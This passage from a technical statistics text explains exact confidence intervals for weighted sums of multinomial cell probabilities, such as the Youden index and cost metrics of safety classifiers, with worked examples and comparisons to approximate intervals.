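$$G_L(y \mid L) = \sup_{\mathbf{p}:\ \mathbf{p}'\mathbf{w}\,\le\, L} P(Y \ge y \mid \mathbf{p}), \qquad G_U(y \mid L) = \sup_{\mathbf{p}:\ \mathbf{p}'\mathbf{w}\,\ge\, L} P(Y \le y \mid \mathbf{p}).$$

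The supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the value that the probabilities approach if they never quite reach a largest one. Batterton and colleagues write the first function as 1 minus an infimum, the smallest probability of a result below $y$, which comes to the same thing. The limits are then

$$L_L = \inf\{L : G_L(y \mid L) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\}, \qquad L_U = \sup\{L : G_U(y \mid L) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\}.$$

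If $y$ is the highest possible result, the upper limit is the highest possible value of the metric, and similarly at the bottom.

To find the lower limit, the tester starts at the lowest possible value of the metric and moves up. At each value, the tester checks whether any set of rates with a metric that low would produce a result at least as good as the observed one more than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the point where such a set first exists.

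The interval's coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. To prove this, let $\mathbf{p}_0$ be the true cell probabilities and $L_0$ the true value of the metric. The lower limit exceeds $L_0$ only if the result $y$ is so high that $Y \ge y$ has a probability of at most $\alpha/2$ under every set of cell probabilities with a metric of $L_0$ or less. Let $y_0$ be the lowest such result. Since $\mathbf{p}_0$ is one of these sets, the true probability of $Y \ge y_0$ is at most $\alpha/2$, and so is the probability that the lower limit is too high. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit, so the interval misses $L_0$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

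This argument doesn't depend on the sample size or on fiducial probability. Fisher's extension to several parameters failed because nothing guaranteed coverage when he moved from many parameters to one. Here the supremum guarantees it, because it takes the worst case over all candidate values of the nuisance parameters, and these always include the true values.

Other statisticians have used the same idea. Michael, Chen and Tian, in *Exact Inference on a Linear Combination of Multinomial Probabilities*, treat a single multinomial and give a proof of a few lines. They also describe the interval as the range of values $L$ takes over the set of cell probabilities that a test does not reject. Sachs, Gabriel and Fay (2024), in *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem*, prove the guarantee for any continuous function of the cell probabilities,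 including the weighted sum.

The guarantee makes the interval conservative, because the true rates are usually not the least favourable ones and the real error probability on each side is then smaller than $\alpha/2$. Michael and colleagues point out that the amount of excess coverage depends on how much the tail probability varies among sets of cell probabilities with the same $L$. In the table of perfect tests above, the tail probability hardly varies with 20 harmless prompts but varies by a factor of about 800 with 50.

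### Perfect scores, worked by hand

For tests without errors, a few lines of algebra are enough. Suppose that a classifier flags 20 of 20 harmful prompts and 0 of 20 harmless ones, so the estimated Youden index is 1. No result is higher, so the tail contains only this one, and its probability is

$$P(Y \ge 1 \mid d, f) = d^{20}(1-f)^{20}.$$

If $d - f = L$, then $d$ and $1-f$ add up to $1+L$. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the least favourable case is $d = 1-f = (1+L)/2$. The lower limit solves

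$$\left(\frac{1+L}{2}\right)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad L_L = 2 \times 0.025^{1/40} - 1 = 0.824.$$

Without this method, a tester could calculate a separate limit for each rate and subtract one from the other. For both limits to hold with the same confidence, each can have an error probability of only 1.25% (a Bonferroni correction, which splits the permitted error between the statements). The detection rate is then at least $0.0125^{1/20} = 80.3\%$, the false-positive rate is at most 19.7%, and the Youden index is at least 0.606. This bound is valid but needlessly low. If both rates were at those limits, a perfect test result would have a probability of $0.0125^2$, or about 0.016%. The single interval excludes such combinations because it is calculated from both rows together.

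If the tester adds 30 harmless prompts, again without a false alarm, the tail probability becomes $d^{20}(1-f)^{50}$. Any false-positive rate above zero lowers this probability sharply, so the least favourable case puts all of the shortfall in the smaller row, with $f = 0$ and $d = L$. The equation reduces to $L^{20} = 0.025$, which gives a bound of 0.832, exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit for the detection rate alone.

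So 30 more harmless prompts raise the bound by less than one percentage point, and the bound stops rising at 25 harmless prompts. With $n_1$ harmful and $n_2$ harmless prompts and no errors, the least favourable false-positive rate is zero once $n_1/n_2$ is below the bound, and $20/25$ is below 0.832. A tester who has 20 prompts for a rare harm needs more harmful prompts to raise the lower limit on $J$. The additional harmless prompts still improve the limit on the false-positive rate, and they would also affect the limit on $J$ if some of them produced false alarms.

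The third case is an average over harm categories. A classifier flags all of the prompts in five categories of 10 prompts each, and the metric is the unweighted mean of the five detection rates. The probability of a perfect test is $d_1^{10} d_2^{10} d_3^{10} d_4^{10} d_5^{10}$. For a fixed mean it is again largest when all rates are equal, so

$$L^{50} = 0.025, \qquad L_L = 0.025^{1/50} = 0.929.$$

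For each category alone, the lower limit is only 0.69. The limit for the average is much higher because the average can be low only if several categories are poor or one is very poor, and either would probably have produced a miss. But a high limit for the average doesn't rule out a weak category. Four detection rates of 100% and one of 69% have a mean of 94%, which is above the limit for the average.

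The bound changes when categories are weighted by traffic. Suppose that one category makes up 60% of harmful traffic and the other four 10% each, still with 10 prompts per category and no misses. The lowest weighted rate consistent with these results comes from lowering the detection rate in the large category and leaving the others at 100%. A perfect test then has a probability of $d_1^{10}$, so $d_1$ can fall to 0.692, and the bound is $0.6 \times 0.692 + 0.4 = 0.815$. With equal weights, the same 50 successes gave a bound of 0.929. If a developer plans to report a traffic-weighted rate, the common categories should have more of the test prompts.

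The bounds 0.824 and 0.929 are rescaled Clopper–Pearson limits, because $0.025^{1/40}$ and $0.025^{1/50}$ are the lower limits for 40 successes out of 40 and 50 out of 50. Batterton derives the general rule that if all rows have the same size and all errors have the same weight, the tester can pool the errors from all rows, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the total and rescale it. For two errors of either kind, misses or false alarms, among 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, the pooled interval for the share of correct labels is 83.1% to 99.4%, so the interval for $J$ is 0.66 to 0.99.

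The rule is slightly inexact. After a single error, the least favourable case for the upper limit puts all of the error probability in one row, and pooling gives a slightly different limit. With 20 prompts per row, the difference is in the seventh decimal place, which is too small to matter.

### Enumerating a two-by-two table

The algebra is harder when a test makes errors and the rows differ in size, but a computer can list every possible two-by-two table because there are only $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)$ of them. In the example from the first section, a classifier flagged 18 of 20 harmful prompts and 1 of 50 harmless ones, so there are $21 \times 51 = 1071$ possible tables. The estimated Youden index is $0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88$.

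For the lower limit, the tester needs the tables with an index of 0.88 or more, and there are 13:

- 20 detections with 0 to 6 false alarms
- 19 detections with 0 to 3 false alarms
- 18 detections with 0 or 1 false alarm

Let $B_j$ be the probability of at most $j$ false alarms among 50 harmless prompts. The tail probability is

$$P(Y \ge 0.88 \mid d, f) = d^{20} B_6 + 20\,d^{19}(1-d)\,B_3 + 190\,d^{18}(1-d)^2 B_1.$$

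For each candidate $L$, a program sets $d = L + f$, tries values of $f$ in small steps from 0 to $1-L$, and keeps the largest result. The lower limit is 0.674, where the least favourable rates are about 70% for detection and about 2.3% for false positives. The same procedure for the other tail gives an upper limit of 0.972. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so its interval is 0.837 to 0.986. Subtracting two separate Bonferroni limits would have given a lower limit of about 0.53 for $J$.

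The lower limit for $J$ is close to 0.683, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the detection rate, as it is with 50 clean harmless prompts. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful prompts.

Agresti and Min describe an interval for the difference of two proportions that Santner and Snell proposed in 1980. It uses the same statistic, the same two tails and the same maximisation over the free rate as the 2021 method, so the two methods give the same interval for the Youden index. Batterton and colleagues extend the approach to any number of rows and labels and to any weights.

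A known weakness of the old interval, which the new one shares, is that it orders tables only by their value of $Y$, so tables with the same value get the same interval. With 10 prompts in each row, a classifier that flags 5 harmful and 3 harmless prompts gets the same interval for $J$, −0.283 to 0.620, as one that flags 2 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In the example above, a table with 20 detections and 6 false alarms gets the same interval as the observed table. Agresti and Min report that these ties make the interval more conservative, because all the tied tables enter the tail at once.

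### The algorithm for larger tables

The number of possible tables grows quickly with the number of rows and labels. A row with $n$ items and $M$ labels has $\binom{n+M-1}{M-1}$ possible results, and the number of tables is the product of these counts over all rows. The kidney data in the 2021 paper, with classes of 32, 18 and 14 patients and three possible labels, have $561 \times 190 \times 120$, or about 12.8 million, possible tables.

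If all the errors in a row have the same weight, the tester can merge them into one cell and treat the row as binomial, as Batterton does. In the kidney data, this is possible only for the 32 patients with normal kidney function, because their two possible errors have the same weight. Merging those two cells still leaves about 750,000 tables ($33 \times 190 \times 120$).

Batterton and colleagues avoid the list of tables with a Fourier transform, which turns the distribution of a sum of independent quantities into a product. Every item in row $k$ adds $w_{m,k}/n_k$ to $Y$ if it falls into cell $m$. The transform of the distribution of $Y$ is therefore

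$$\varphi_Y(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(\sum_m p_{m,k}\, e^{\,i t\, w_{m,k}/n_k}\right)^{n_k}.$$

A computer evaluates this product at evenly spaced values of $t$ and inverts the transform to get the probability of each possible value of $Y$. Adding the probabilities of all values up to $y$ gives $P(Y \le y \mid \mathbf{p})$, exact apart from rounding error.

This calculation works for one set of cell probabilities, but the method needs the least favourable set. For a given $L$, the program draws 20 random sets with $\mathbf{p}'\mathbf{w} = L$ and keeps the one with the largest tail probability. It then makes 20 random changes to that set, one after another, and keeps each change only if it raises the tail probability. The changes get smaller at each step, so the search settles near a good solution. The numbers of draws and changes are tuning parameters, and Batterton and colleagues found that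 20 of each gave reasonable results.

A standard root-finding routine repeats this search for different values of $L$ until the tail probability is close enough to $\alpha/2$. It runs once for each limit. One interval took about 2 to 8 seconds in the simulated scenarios and around 360 seconds for the kidney data.

The difference comes mainly from the number of values that $Y$ can take. In a simulated scenario with three rows of 20 items and whole-number weights up to 5, $Y$ is a multiple of 1/20 between 0 and 9, so it has at most 181 values. In the kidney data, the smallest common multiple of the three sample sizes is 2,016, and the grid between the lowest and highest possible cost has 38,305 points. Six minutes is no obstacle for a single published result, but it would be for a table with hundreds of entries. A tester can save a lot of time by choosing equal row sizes.

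The R package xactonomial, by Sachs and colleagues, is a more general alternative that accepts any continuous function of the cell probabilities. It does list the tables, so its practical limit is about 13 items in each of three rows with four labels. Sachs and colleagues report reasonable computing times for total sample sizes up to about 60, which is enough for a small harm category but not for most complete benchmarks.

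### Where the computed interval departs from the theorem

The coverage proof applies to limits that use the true supremum and the true weights. The published algorithm calculates slightly different limits, and Batterton and colleagues state two assumptions that they support with simulations but don't prove.

The first assumption is that the candidate cell probabilities can be limited to those with a metric of exactly $L$, as the program does. The theorem considers all those with a metric of at most $L$, or at least $L$ for the upper limit. In the earlier thesis, Batterton introduced these inequalities because a small increase in one error probability changes the cost by a different amount depending on the cell, and argued that coverage would not be guaranteed without them.

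This assumption is always true. Suppose we draw a test set from any cell probabilities with a metric of $L_1$, then move each item, with probability $t$, to the cell in its row that has the largest weight. No move can lower $Y$, so the probability that $Y \ge y$ can't fall. The modified test set is a draw from new cell probabilities, whose metric rises continuously from $L_1$ to its maximum as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, passing through every possible value $L_2$ above $L_1$. The largest tail probability at $L_2$ is therefore at least as large as the one at $L_1$, so searching below $L$ can't find a larger tail probability than searching at $L$ itself. Moving items to the cells with the smallest weights proves the corresponding result for the upper limit.

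The second assumption is that the random search comes close enough to the supremum. This is a real weakness because the search can underestimate the largest tail probability but never overestimate it. If the calculated probability is too small, the root-finder moves further inward to reach $\alpha/2$, which makes the lower limit too high and the upper limit too low. Batterton and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the conservatism of the exact interval to compensate. That is plausible for most true rates, but the interval has no excess coverage when the true rates are close to the least favourable ones. The lowest coverage in their simulations was 94.7%, slightly below the guaranteed level.

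This can happen, for example, when a classifier makes no errors on 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The least favourable false-positive rate is then exactly zero, at the edge of the permitted range. A search that never tried a rate below 1% would give a lower limit of 0.843 instead of 0.832.

Sachs and colleagues describe a more extreme example for their own algorithm, whose calculated p-value also never exceeds the exact one. All 20 items in a ten-cell multinomial fall into the first cell, and the algorithm must find the largest probability of this result when the first cell's probability is at most $0.1^{1/20}$, or 89.1%. The answer is 10%. But if cell probabilities are drawn uniformly, only about one draw in two million gives the first cell more than 80%, so the search takes a very long time to get near the answer. They improve the search a great deal by drawing candidates near the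 observed proportions and by using the gradient of the tail probability to increase it.

The 2021 algorithm is less exposed to this problem because it draws only candidates with the right value of $L$. But 40 attempts are not many if ten harm categories leave nine rates free. A good safety classifier also produces results with few or no errors, and these push the least favourable rates towards the edges.

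Batterton and colleagues recommend calculating the limits a few times to see whether they agree. Because search error can only make the interval too narrow, the tester can also keep the lowest of the lower limits and the highest of the upper ones. It also helps to add obvious candidates to the random ones, such as equal rates in all rows, or all of the shortfall in one row. A two-by-two table doesn't need a random search, because a fine grid over the one free rate takes almost no time.

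The weights are another source of error. The Fourier method needs the values of $Y$ to lie on an evenly spaced grid, and in the kidney application Batterton and colleagues rounded the weights to whole numbers. Each weight was the cost of an error multiplied by the share of patients in that class. Labelling a failing transplant as normal had a cost of 45 and a class share of 0.22, so the weight was 9.9, which became 10. Another weight of 1.12 became 1. (With the counts and costs that they print, the estimated cost of their best classifier is 3.72 before rounding and 3.68 after it. They report 3.336, which neither set of weights reproduces.)

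These changes are small compared with an interval from 1.3 to 6.0. Rounding can cause much larger errors for safety classifiers, because the harms with the highest costs are often rare in traffic. If a category makes up 0.1% of traffic and a miss has a cost of 400, the weight is 0.4, which rounds to 0. The interval would then have the right coverage only for a metric that ignores every miss in that category.

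A tester can multiply all weights by 10 or 100 before rounding and divide the limits by the same factor afterwards, but the finer grid makes the calculation longer. Alternatively, the tester can keep the coarse grid and restore the guarantee by lowering the lower limit and raising the upper limit by the most that rounding could shift the metric. Because the probabilities in each row add up to 1, this shift is at most the sum of the largest rounding error in each row, which is $0 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22$ for the kidney weights. The widened interval contains the metric with the original weights whenever the interval before widening contains the metric with the rounded weights.

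## How the exact interval compares with other intervals for weighted sums

Batterton and colleagues compared their interval with two large-sample methods from the 1960s and report that theirs has better coverage and is often shorter. The coverage result is solid, but the length result depends on what the older methods were designed to do. The comparison also leaves out several newer intervals.

### The simulations of 2021

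Batterton and colleagues simulated four metrics, which they call scenarios A to D.

- Scenario A imitates the expected cost of a test with three classes. It has three rows with three labels each, and the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 5.
- Scenario B has two rows with four labels each and weights from 0 to 3.
- Scenario C is the difference between two proportions, like the Youden index.
- Scenario D sets the first label in each row against all the others, with three labels in one row and four in the other. This could happen when a developer combines an old classifier with a newer one that makes finer distinctions.

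Each row had 5, 10, 15 or 20 items, except in scenario D, where they simulated only 10.

For each scenario, the comparison used 1,000 values of the metric across its range and 1,000 random sets of cell probabilities for each value. At each of these million sets, the coverage of the exact interval was calculated directly, and the coverage of the large-sample intervals was estimated from 500 simulated test sets. The lowest coverage among the million sets is the estimate of each interval's minimum coverage.

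| Estimated minimum coverage of the exact interval | 5 items per row | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 95.11% | 95.10% | 94.96% | 94.96% |
| Scenario B | 94.68% | 94.92% | 94.90% | 94.93% |
| Scenario C | 96.11% | 95.80% | 95.06% | 95.18% |
| Scenario D | | 94.92% | | |

Seven of the 13 values are slightly below 95%, although the theorem guarantees at least 95%. Simulation noise can't explain this, because the coverages were calculated rather than estimated. The likely cause is the random search described in the previous section, which can only make the interval too narrow. The true minimum may also be a little lower than the table shows, since a million random sets can miss the worst one. But the largest shortfall is a third of a percentage point, which would hardly ever change a conclusion about a classifier. Average coverage was well above 95% (97.8% in scenario D).

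The large-sample methods did much worse. Scenarios A and B used an interval that Gold published in 1963, and scenario C used a variant that Leo Goodman published in 1964. Neither can handle scenario D, where the rows have different numbers of labels. Both take the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, so they fail in the same way as the Wald interval. In scenario A with 10 items per row, Gold's interval had an average coverage of 93% and a minimum of zero. For example, a classifier that labels 99.9% of the items in each row correctly makes no errors in 97% of tests ($0.999^{30}$), and in each of those tests the interval is a single point that excludes the true cost.

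### The coverage-adjusted version

For users who care more about a short interval than about guaranteed coverage, Batterton and colleagues extend Thulin's adjustment to weighted sums, again replacing $\alpha$ with a larger $\alpha'$ so that coverage averages 95%. Finding $\alpha'$ takes a lot of computing, because a program has to calculate the limits for every possible estimate, average the coverage, and repeat this for several values of $\alpha'$.

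They did this for scenario A with 10 items per row and found $\alpha' = 0.138$.

| Scenario A, 10 items per row | Average coverage | Minimum coverage | Length relative to the exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | above 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Coverage-adjusted | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Gold | 93% | 0% | about 115% |

They report that the adjusted interval is 66% as long as Gold's on average, which gives the last figure in the table. In theory, the adjusted interval's coverage can't fall below $1 - 0.138$, or 86.2%, so the reported minimum of 85% is again slightly too low.

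A reduction of a quarter in average length is large, but the average is an odd one for a safety classifier. Batterton and colleagues gave equal weight to every value of the metric, which runs from 0 to 9 in scenario A. A classifier that picks one of the three labels at random has an expected cost of 5, so almost half of the weight goes to classifiers that are worse than random guessing. A tester who wants this adjustment should average over costs that a real classifier might have.

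### Three classifiers for kidney patients

The application in the 2021 paper shows how wide the exact interval can be in practice. The data came from 64 patients, six months after a kidney transplant. Thirty-two had normal kidney function, 18 had normal function with protein in the urine, and 14 had chronic allograft nephropathy, a main cause of transplant failure. Doctors need a biopsy to diagnose nephropathy, so researchers wanted to know whether urine markers could identify it instead. Batterton and colleagues compared three classifiers based on those markers: a decision rule with two thresholds, a Bayesian tree model and a multinomial regression.

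| Classifier | Wrong labels among 64 | Failing transplants found among 14 | Expected cost | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | 18 | 11 | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.99 |
| Bayesian trees | 15 | 10 | 3.75 | 1.70 to 6.39 |
| Multinomial regression | 23 | 4 | 7.32 | 4.70 to 10.01 |

The tree model makes the fewest errors, but the decision rule has the lowest cost, because it misses fewer failing transplants and those misses are the most expensive errors. A safety team would face the same reversal if one classifier made fewer errors overall and another missed fewer prompts about weapons. (These are the reported costs, which the printed counts do not quite reproduce, but the order is the same either way.)

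All three intervals overlap. Batterton and colleagues conclude that the data do not show whether the decision rule or the tree model is better, and that more data may be needed to choose. This is right for those two, whose intervals are almost the same. The same conclusion may be too cautious for the regression, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the classifiers is clear. All three classifiers also labelled the same patients, which a comparison of separate intervals does not take into account. Batterton and colleagues chose the decision rule's thresholds to minimise errors and mention no separate test data. If they used none, the rule's true cost is probably higher than the estimate.

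### Is Gold's interval a fair comparison?

An exact interval that is also shorter than a large-sample one sounds too good to be true. The explanation is that Gold's interval was built for a harder task. Goodman (1965), in *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, gives the formula for a single multinomial with $k$ cells and $N$ items:

$$\hat L \pm \sqrt{A\,S^2/N},$$

where $S^2$ is the estimated variance of the weight that one item contributes, and $A$ is the upper 5% point of a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With this $A$, the intervals for all possible weighted sums are correct at the same time with a probability of about 95%. A tester could look at the counts, invent any set of weights and still have that protection. The price is a longer interval for each sum.

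For several rows, the degrees of freedom are the number of rows times one less than the number of labels. Scenarios A and B both have six degrees of freedom, so $A = 12.6$ and the interval is $\pm 3.55$ standard errors. An interval for a single weighted sum chosen in advance needs only $\pm 1.96$ standard errors, so Gold's interval is 1.81 times as long as the ordinary Wald interval.

Batterton and colleagues don't report the multiplier they used, but their results fit the larger multiplier. If Gold's interval had been $\pm 1.96$ standard errors, the coverage-adjusted interval, at 66% of that length, would have been about $\pm 1.3$ standard errors. It would have contained the true value only about 80% of the time in the middle of the range, which is inconsistent with an average coverage of 95%.

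Dividing the length of Gold's interval by 1.81 gives the length of an ordinary Wald interval, which is a fairer comparison. In scenario A with 10 items per row, the exact interval is about 1.6 times as long as the ordinary Wald interval, and the coverage-adjusted interval is about 1.2 times as long. Both figures are rough because they combine averages of ratios. The ordinary Wald interval would have even lower coverage than the 93% reported for Gold's, so it isn't a better choice. But the exact interval isn't shorter than a large-sample interval made for the same purpose.

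In scenario C, Goodman's 1964 variant covers only contrasts, which are comparisons between rows whose weights cancel out. With two rows and two labels there is one degree of freedom, so Goodman's interval is the ordinary Wald interval, and the exact interval should no longer be shorter. In an example from the previous section, a classifier flags 5 of 10 harmful prompts and 3 of 10 harmless ones. The exact interval for the Youden index runs from −0.283 to 0.620, which is longer than the Wald interval, from −0.220 to 0.620.

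Goodman had already described the remedy in 1965. For $M$ weighted sums chosen in advance, the tester divides $\alpha$ by $M$ and uses the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. When Gold's formula has six degrees of freedom, Goodman's intervals are shorter than Gold's for up to about 130 weighted sums. Goodman's example used 870 machines that had failed in ten different ways. His intervals for the share of each failure type were a third shorter than published ones that used the larger multiplier. The published intervals were meant to have a 10% chance of at least one error, but the actual chance was below 0.2%.

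### Newer approximate intervals for one weighted sum

By 2021 statisticians had developed several better approximations for a weighted sum of binomial proportions, but the simulations include none of them. As published, these approximations require every row to have only two outcomes, so they could not have replaced Gold's interval in scenarios A and B, but they could have been tested in scenario C. They apply to most metrics that testers report for safety classifiers, including the Youden index, balanced accuracy and a detection rate averaged over harm categories.

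Suppose there are $K$ rows, the classifier flags $x_k$ of the $n_k$ items in row $k$, and the metric is $L = \sum_k w_k p_k$.

The simplest of these methods is the adjusted Wald interval. *An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2004) extended it from one or two proportions to any number. The tester adds $2/K$ flagged and $2/K$ unflagged items to each of the $K$ rows and then uses the Wald formula. With one row, this is the familiar rule of adding two successes and two failures. With two rows, the tester adds one flagged and one unflagged item to each.

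The score interval generalises Wilson's. For each candidate value $\lambda$ of the metric, a program finds the rates $\tilde p_k$ that make the observed table most probable among all rates with $L = \lambda$. It keeps $\lambda$ if

$$|\hat L - \lambda| \le 1.96\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\tilde p_k(1-\tilde p_k)/n_k}.$$

Like the exact method, the score method examines every candidate value of the weighted sum and must handle the individual rates that the value leaves undetermined. It uses the most plausible rates and a normal approximation, whereas the exact method uses the least favourable rates and exact probabilities.

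Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang (2017), in *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters*, avoid the search altogether. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses two beta distributions, one for each limit. They replace these with a single distribution in between, which has parameters $x_k + \tfrac12$ and $n_k - x_k + \tfrac12$. Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, $l_k$ and $u_k$, are the limits of the Jeffreys interval for that row. When all weights are positive, the interval for the weighted sum is

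$$\hat L - \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2(\hat p_k - l_k)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat L + \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2(u_k - \hat p_k)^2}.$$

For a negative weight, $l_k$ and $u_k$ swap places. Squaring the distances before combining them gives a shorter interval than simply adding them would, because independent errors in different rows rarely all reach their limits together. A spreadsheet with a beta function can do the calculation. Like the 2021 interval, this one is "fiducial", but it is approximate and has no guaranteed coverage.

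The table applies these methods to two invented tests from the previous section.

| 95% interval for the Youden index | 18 of 20 detected, 1 of 50 false alarms | 20 of 20 detected, 0 of 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.743 to 1.017 | 1 to 1 |
| Gold | 0.709 to 1.051 | 1 to 1 |
| Adjusted Wald | 0.673 to 0.978 | 0.786 to 1.032 |
| Score | 0.674 to 0.960 | 0.825 to 1 |
| Closed-form fiducial | 0.683 to 0.961 | 0.835 to 1 |
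| Exact | 0.674 to 0.972 | 0.824 to 1 |

In the first test, the exact interval is shorter than Gold's and longer than Wald's, as expected from the argument about multipliers. It is only about 4% longer than the score interval, and their lower limits agree to three decimal places. So for a metric with two binomial rows, the guarantee can add very little to the interval's length.

### How accurate are the approximations?

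Krishnamoorthy and colleagues calculated the exact error rates of their interval for the difference between two proportions and compared them with those of a score interval. The table shows four of their 18 settings. An error at the lower limit means the limit was above the true value.

| True rates | Items per row | Score: errors at lower and upper limit | Score: length | Fiducial: errors at lower and upper limit | Fiducial: length |
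|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 10, 10 | 2.1%, 2.1% | 0.79 | 2.1%, 2.1% | 0.75 |
| 65%, 35% | 10, 10 | 1.9%, 2.2% | 0.76 | 1.9%, 3.2% | 0.72 |
| 10%, 10% | 50, 50 | 2.4%, 2.4% | 0.25 | 2.9%, 2.9% | 0.23 |
| 15%, 5% | 250, 50 | 1.2%, 3.1% | 0.17 | 2.0%, 3.3% | 0.15 |

The total error rate of the fiducial interval was above 5% in 14 of the 18 settings, but never above 5.8%. The score interval's error rate was above 5% in two settings, with a maximum of 5.5%. The fiducial interval was often slightly shorter, so the trade-off between length and coverage is about the same for the two methods.

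They also tested weighted sums of three and four proportions, with 5 to 30 items per row and 1,000 random sets of true rates for each design. Average coverage ranged from 94.5% to 95.1% for the fiducial interval and from 93.8% to 95.6% for the score interval. The lowest coverage in any design was 90.2% for the fiducial interval and 88.9% for the score interval. The score interval performed poorly when both the weights and the row sizes were unequal. Its worst case had weights of −1, ½ and 2, with the largest weight on the smallest row.

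In *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions*, Escudeiro, Freitas and Afreixo ran a larger comparison of the same kind, with 10,000 random sets of rates per design. They also found that the score interval's average coverage was between 93.8% and 95.6%. The ordinary Wald interval averaged 94.0% at best. The adjusted Wald interval did well when all rows were large, but with small rows its coverage could fall below 93% for too many sets of rates. Peskun's interval, another method based on the normal distribution, averaged more than 97.3% and was the longest.

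A new version of the adjusted Wald interval has been proposed for data with perfect rows. It divides the added items according to each row's weight and size. If a row has only successes or only failures, it also adds about two more of each when calculating the limit for which that matters. Coverage was below 93% for at most 1.3% of the simulated sets of rates, but the intervals tended to lie too close to the middle of the range. For a good safety classifier, whose rows are often perfect, this can make the lower limit much more conservative than the exact one, even though the exact method guarantees its coverage. With 20 of 20 detections and no false alarms in 20, the new version gives a lower limit of 0.60 for the Youden index, while the exact limit is 0.824.

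Neither study covers nearly perfect classifiers well. The largest true difference among the 18 settings is 0.30, which would be a very poor Youden index, and random rates between 0 and 1 are rarely all close to their ideal values. Yet approximations are most likely to fail for nearly perfect classifiers. For example, a classifier with a detection rate of 99.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% has a Youden index of 0.992. If it makes even one error of either kind on a test of 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, the upper limit of the score interval falls below 0.992. The interval therefore contains the true index only when the classifier makes no errors, which happens 85% of the time. When the interval misses, it makes an excellent classifier look slightly worse than it is, as Wilson's interval does for a single rate.

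Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, but in this example they are small. If the detection rate is 91.5% and the false-positive rate is 8.5%, the true index is 0.83. A perfect test result then happens 2.9% of the time and gives a closed-form fiducial limit of 0.835, which is above the true index. The permitted error on that side is 2.5%.

### Other exact methods

The 2021 interval isn't the shortest exact interval, because it has the same kind of slack as the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Exact interval estimation for the linear combination of binomial proportions* (2024) uses the h-function method to remove some of that slack. The method takes an existing interval, often an approximate one, adjusts it until its coverage is at least 95% everywhere, and then shortens it as far as that guarantee allows. It applies to binomial rows, so it is an alternative to the 2021 interval for the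 Youden index but not for a cost with three different weights in a row. Like the Blaker interval for a single rate, the shortened interval may lose separate control of the two errors.

Another method is to construct an exact confidence region for all the cell probabilities at once, then take the lowest and highest values of the metric within it as the interval. *Confidence regions for the multinomial parameter with small sample size* (Chafaï and Concordet, 2008) describes such a region for one multinomial. For each candidate set of probabilities, the method adds possible results to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches 95%. The candidate belongs to the region if that set includes the observed result. The region's coverage is at least 95% by construction. With three cells and 5 to 20 observations, its coverage was close to 95%, while that of a region based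 on the score method could be much lower.

In one example, an antibiotic was tested on ten samples of *E. coli*. Eight were sensitive, two were intermediate and none were resistant, but the region still allowed for up to 30% resistant bacteria. The same calculation would suit a classifier with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe if it never gave one of those labels in ten tries.

A region for all cells gives intervals that hold for every weighted sum at once, so, like Gold's interval, they are wider than necessary for a single sum. If the same rule is applied to both rows of a test with 20 of 20 detections and 0 of 20 false alarms, the region still includes a detection rate of 88% with a false-positive rate of 12%, so the lower limit for the Youden index can't be higher than 0.76. The exact interval for the index alone starts at 0.824.

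*Exact Minimum-Volume Confidence Set Intersection for Multinomial Outcomes* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses regions defined in the same way. These have the smallest possible volume when averaged over all results, but a region with a small volume can still give a long interval for a particular metric. The regions can also be irregular or split into separate pieces, which makes the metric's lowest and highest values hard to find. Lin and colleagues instead address the narrower problem of whether the regions for two samples overlap. In their example with eight observations per sample, the large-sample regions do not overlap, which suggests a real difference, but the exact regions do. For three labels, their algorithm returns a proven answer or reports that the case is too close to call.

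### Which interval to use

The exact interval of 2021 is the best choice if a release decision or a regulatory claim depends on the limit. Each of its limits is a valid 97.5% bound on its own, and it allows any number of labels and any weights. For the Youden index or balanced accuracy, the approximate intervals are only slightly shorter, so there is little reason to use them. The h-function interval is worth considering when all rows are binomial and both limits matter equally. A tester who wants to choose the weights after seeing the counts needs a confidence region for all cells. For a short list of metrics fixed in advance, calculating an exact interval for each and dividing $\alpha$ by the number of metrics is better.

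The score interval and the closed-form fiducial interval are both good choices for binomial rows if the aim is for about 95% of the intervals in a results table to contain the true value. The fiducial interval is easier to calculate. The adjusted Wald interval is useful as a quick check by hand. When a row has three or more different weights, none of these formulas applies directly, and the coverage-adjusted exact interval is the natural substitute. It shortens the exact interval most where that interval is widest, in cost metrics with several labels and few items per row.

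## Precision, F1 and other ratios of cells

Precision and F1 are ratios, so the intervals for weighted sums do not apply to them directly. But a statement such as "the precision is 40%" is a linear equation in the cell probabilities, which the exact method can test. Testing every possible value of the ratio and keeping those the test does not reject gives an exact interval.

### Turning a ratio into a weighted sum

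Take a fixed-count test and a harmful share $\pi$ that the tester knows from another source. The precision equals $c$ when $\pi d = c\,[\pi d + (1-\pi) f]$, which is the same as

$$W_c = \pi(1-c)\,d - c(1-\pi)\,f = 0.$$

For each candidate $c$, the weights are fixed numbers, so $W_c$ is an ordinary weighted sum. It is positive when the precision is above $c$ and negative when it is below.

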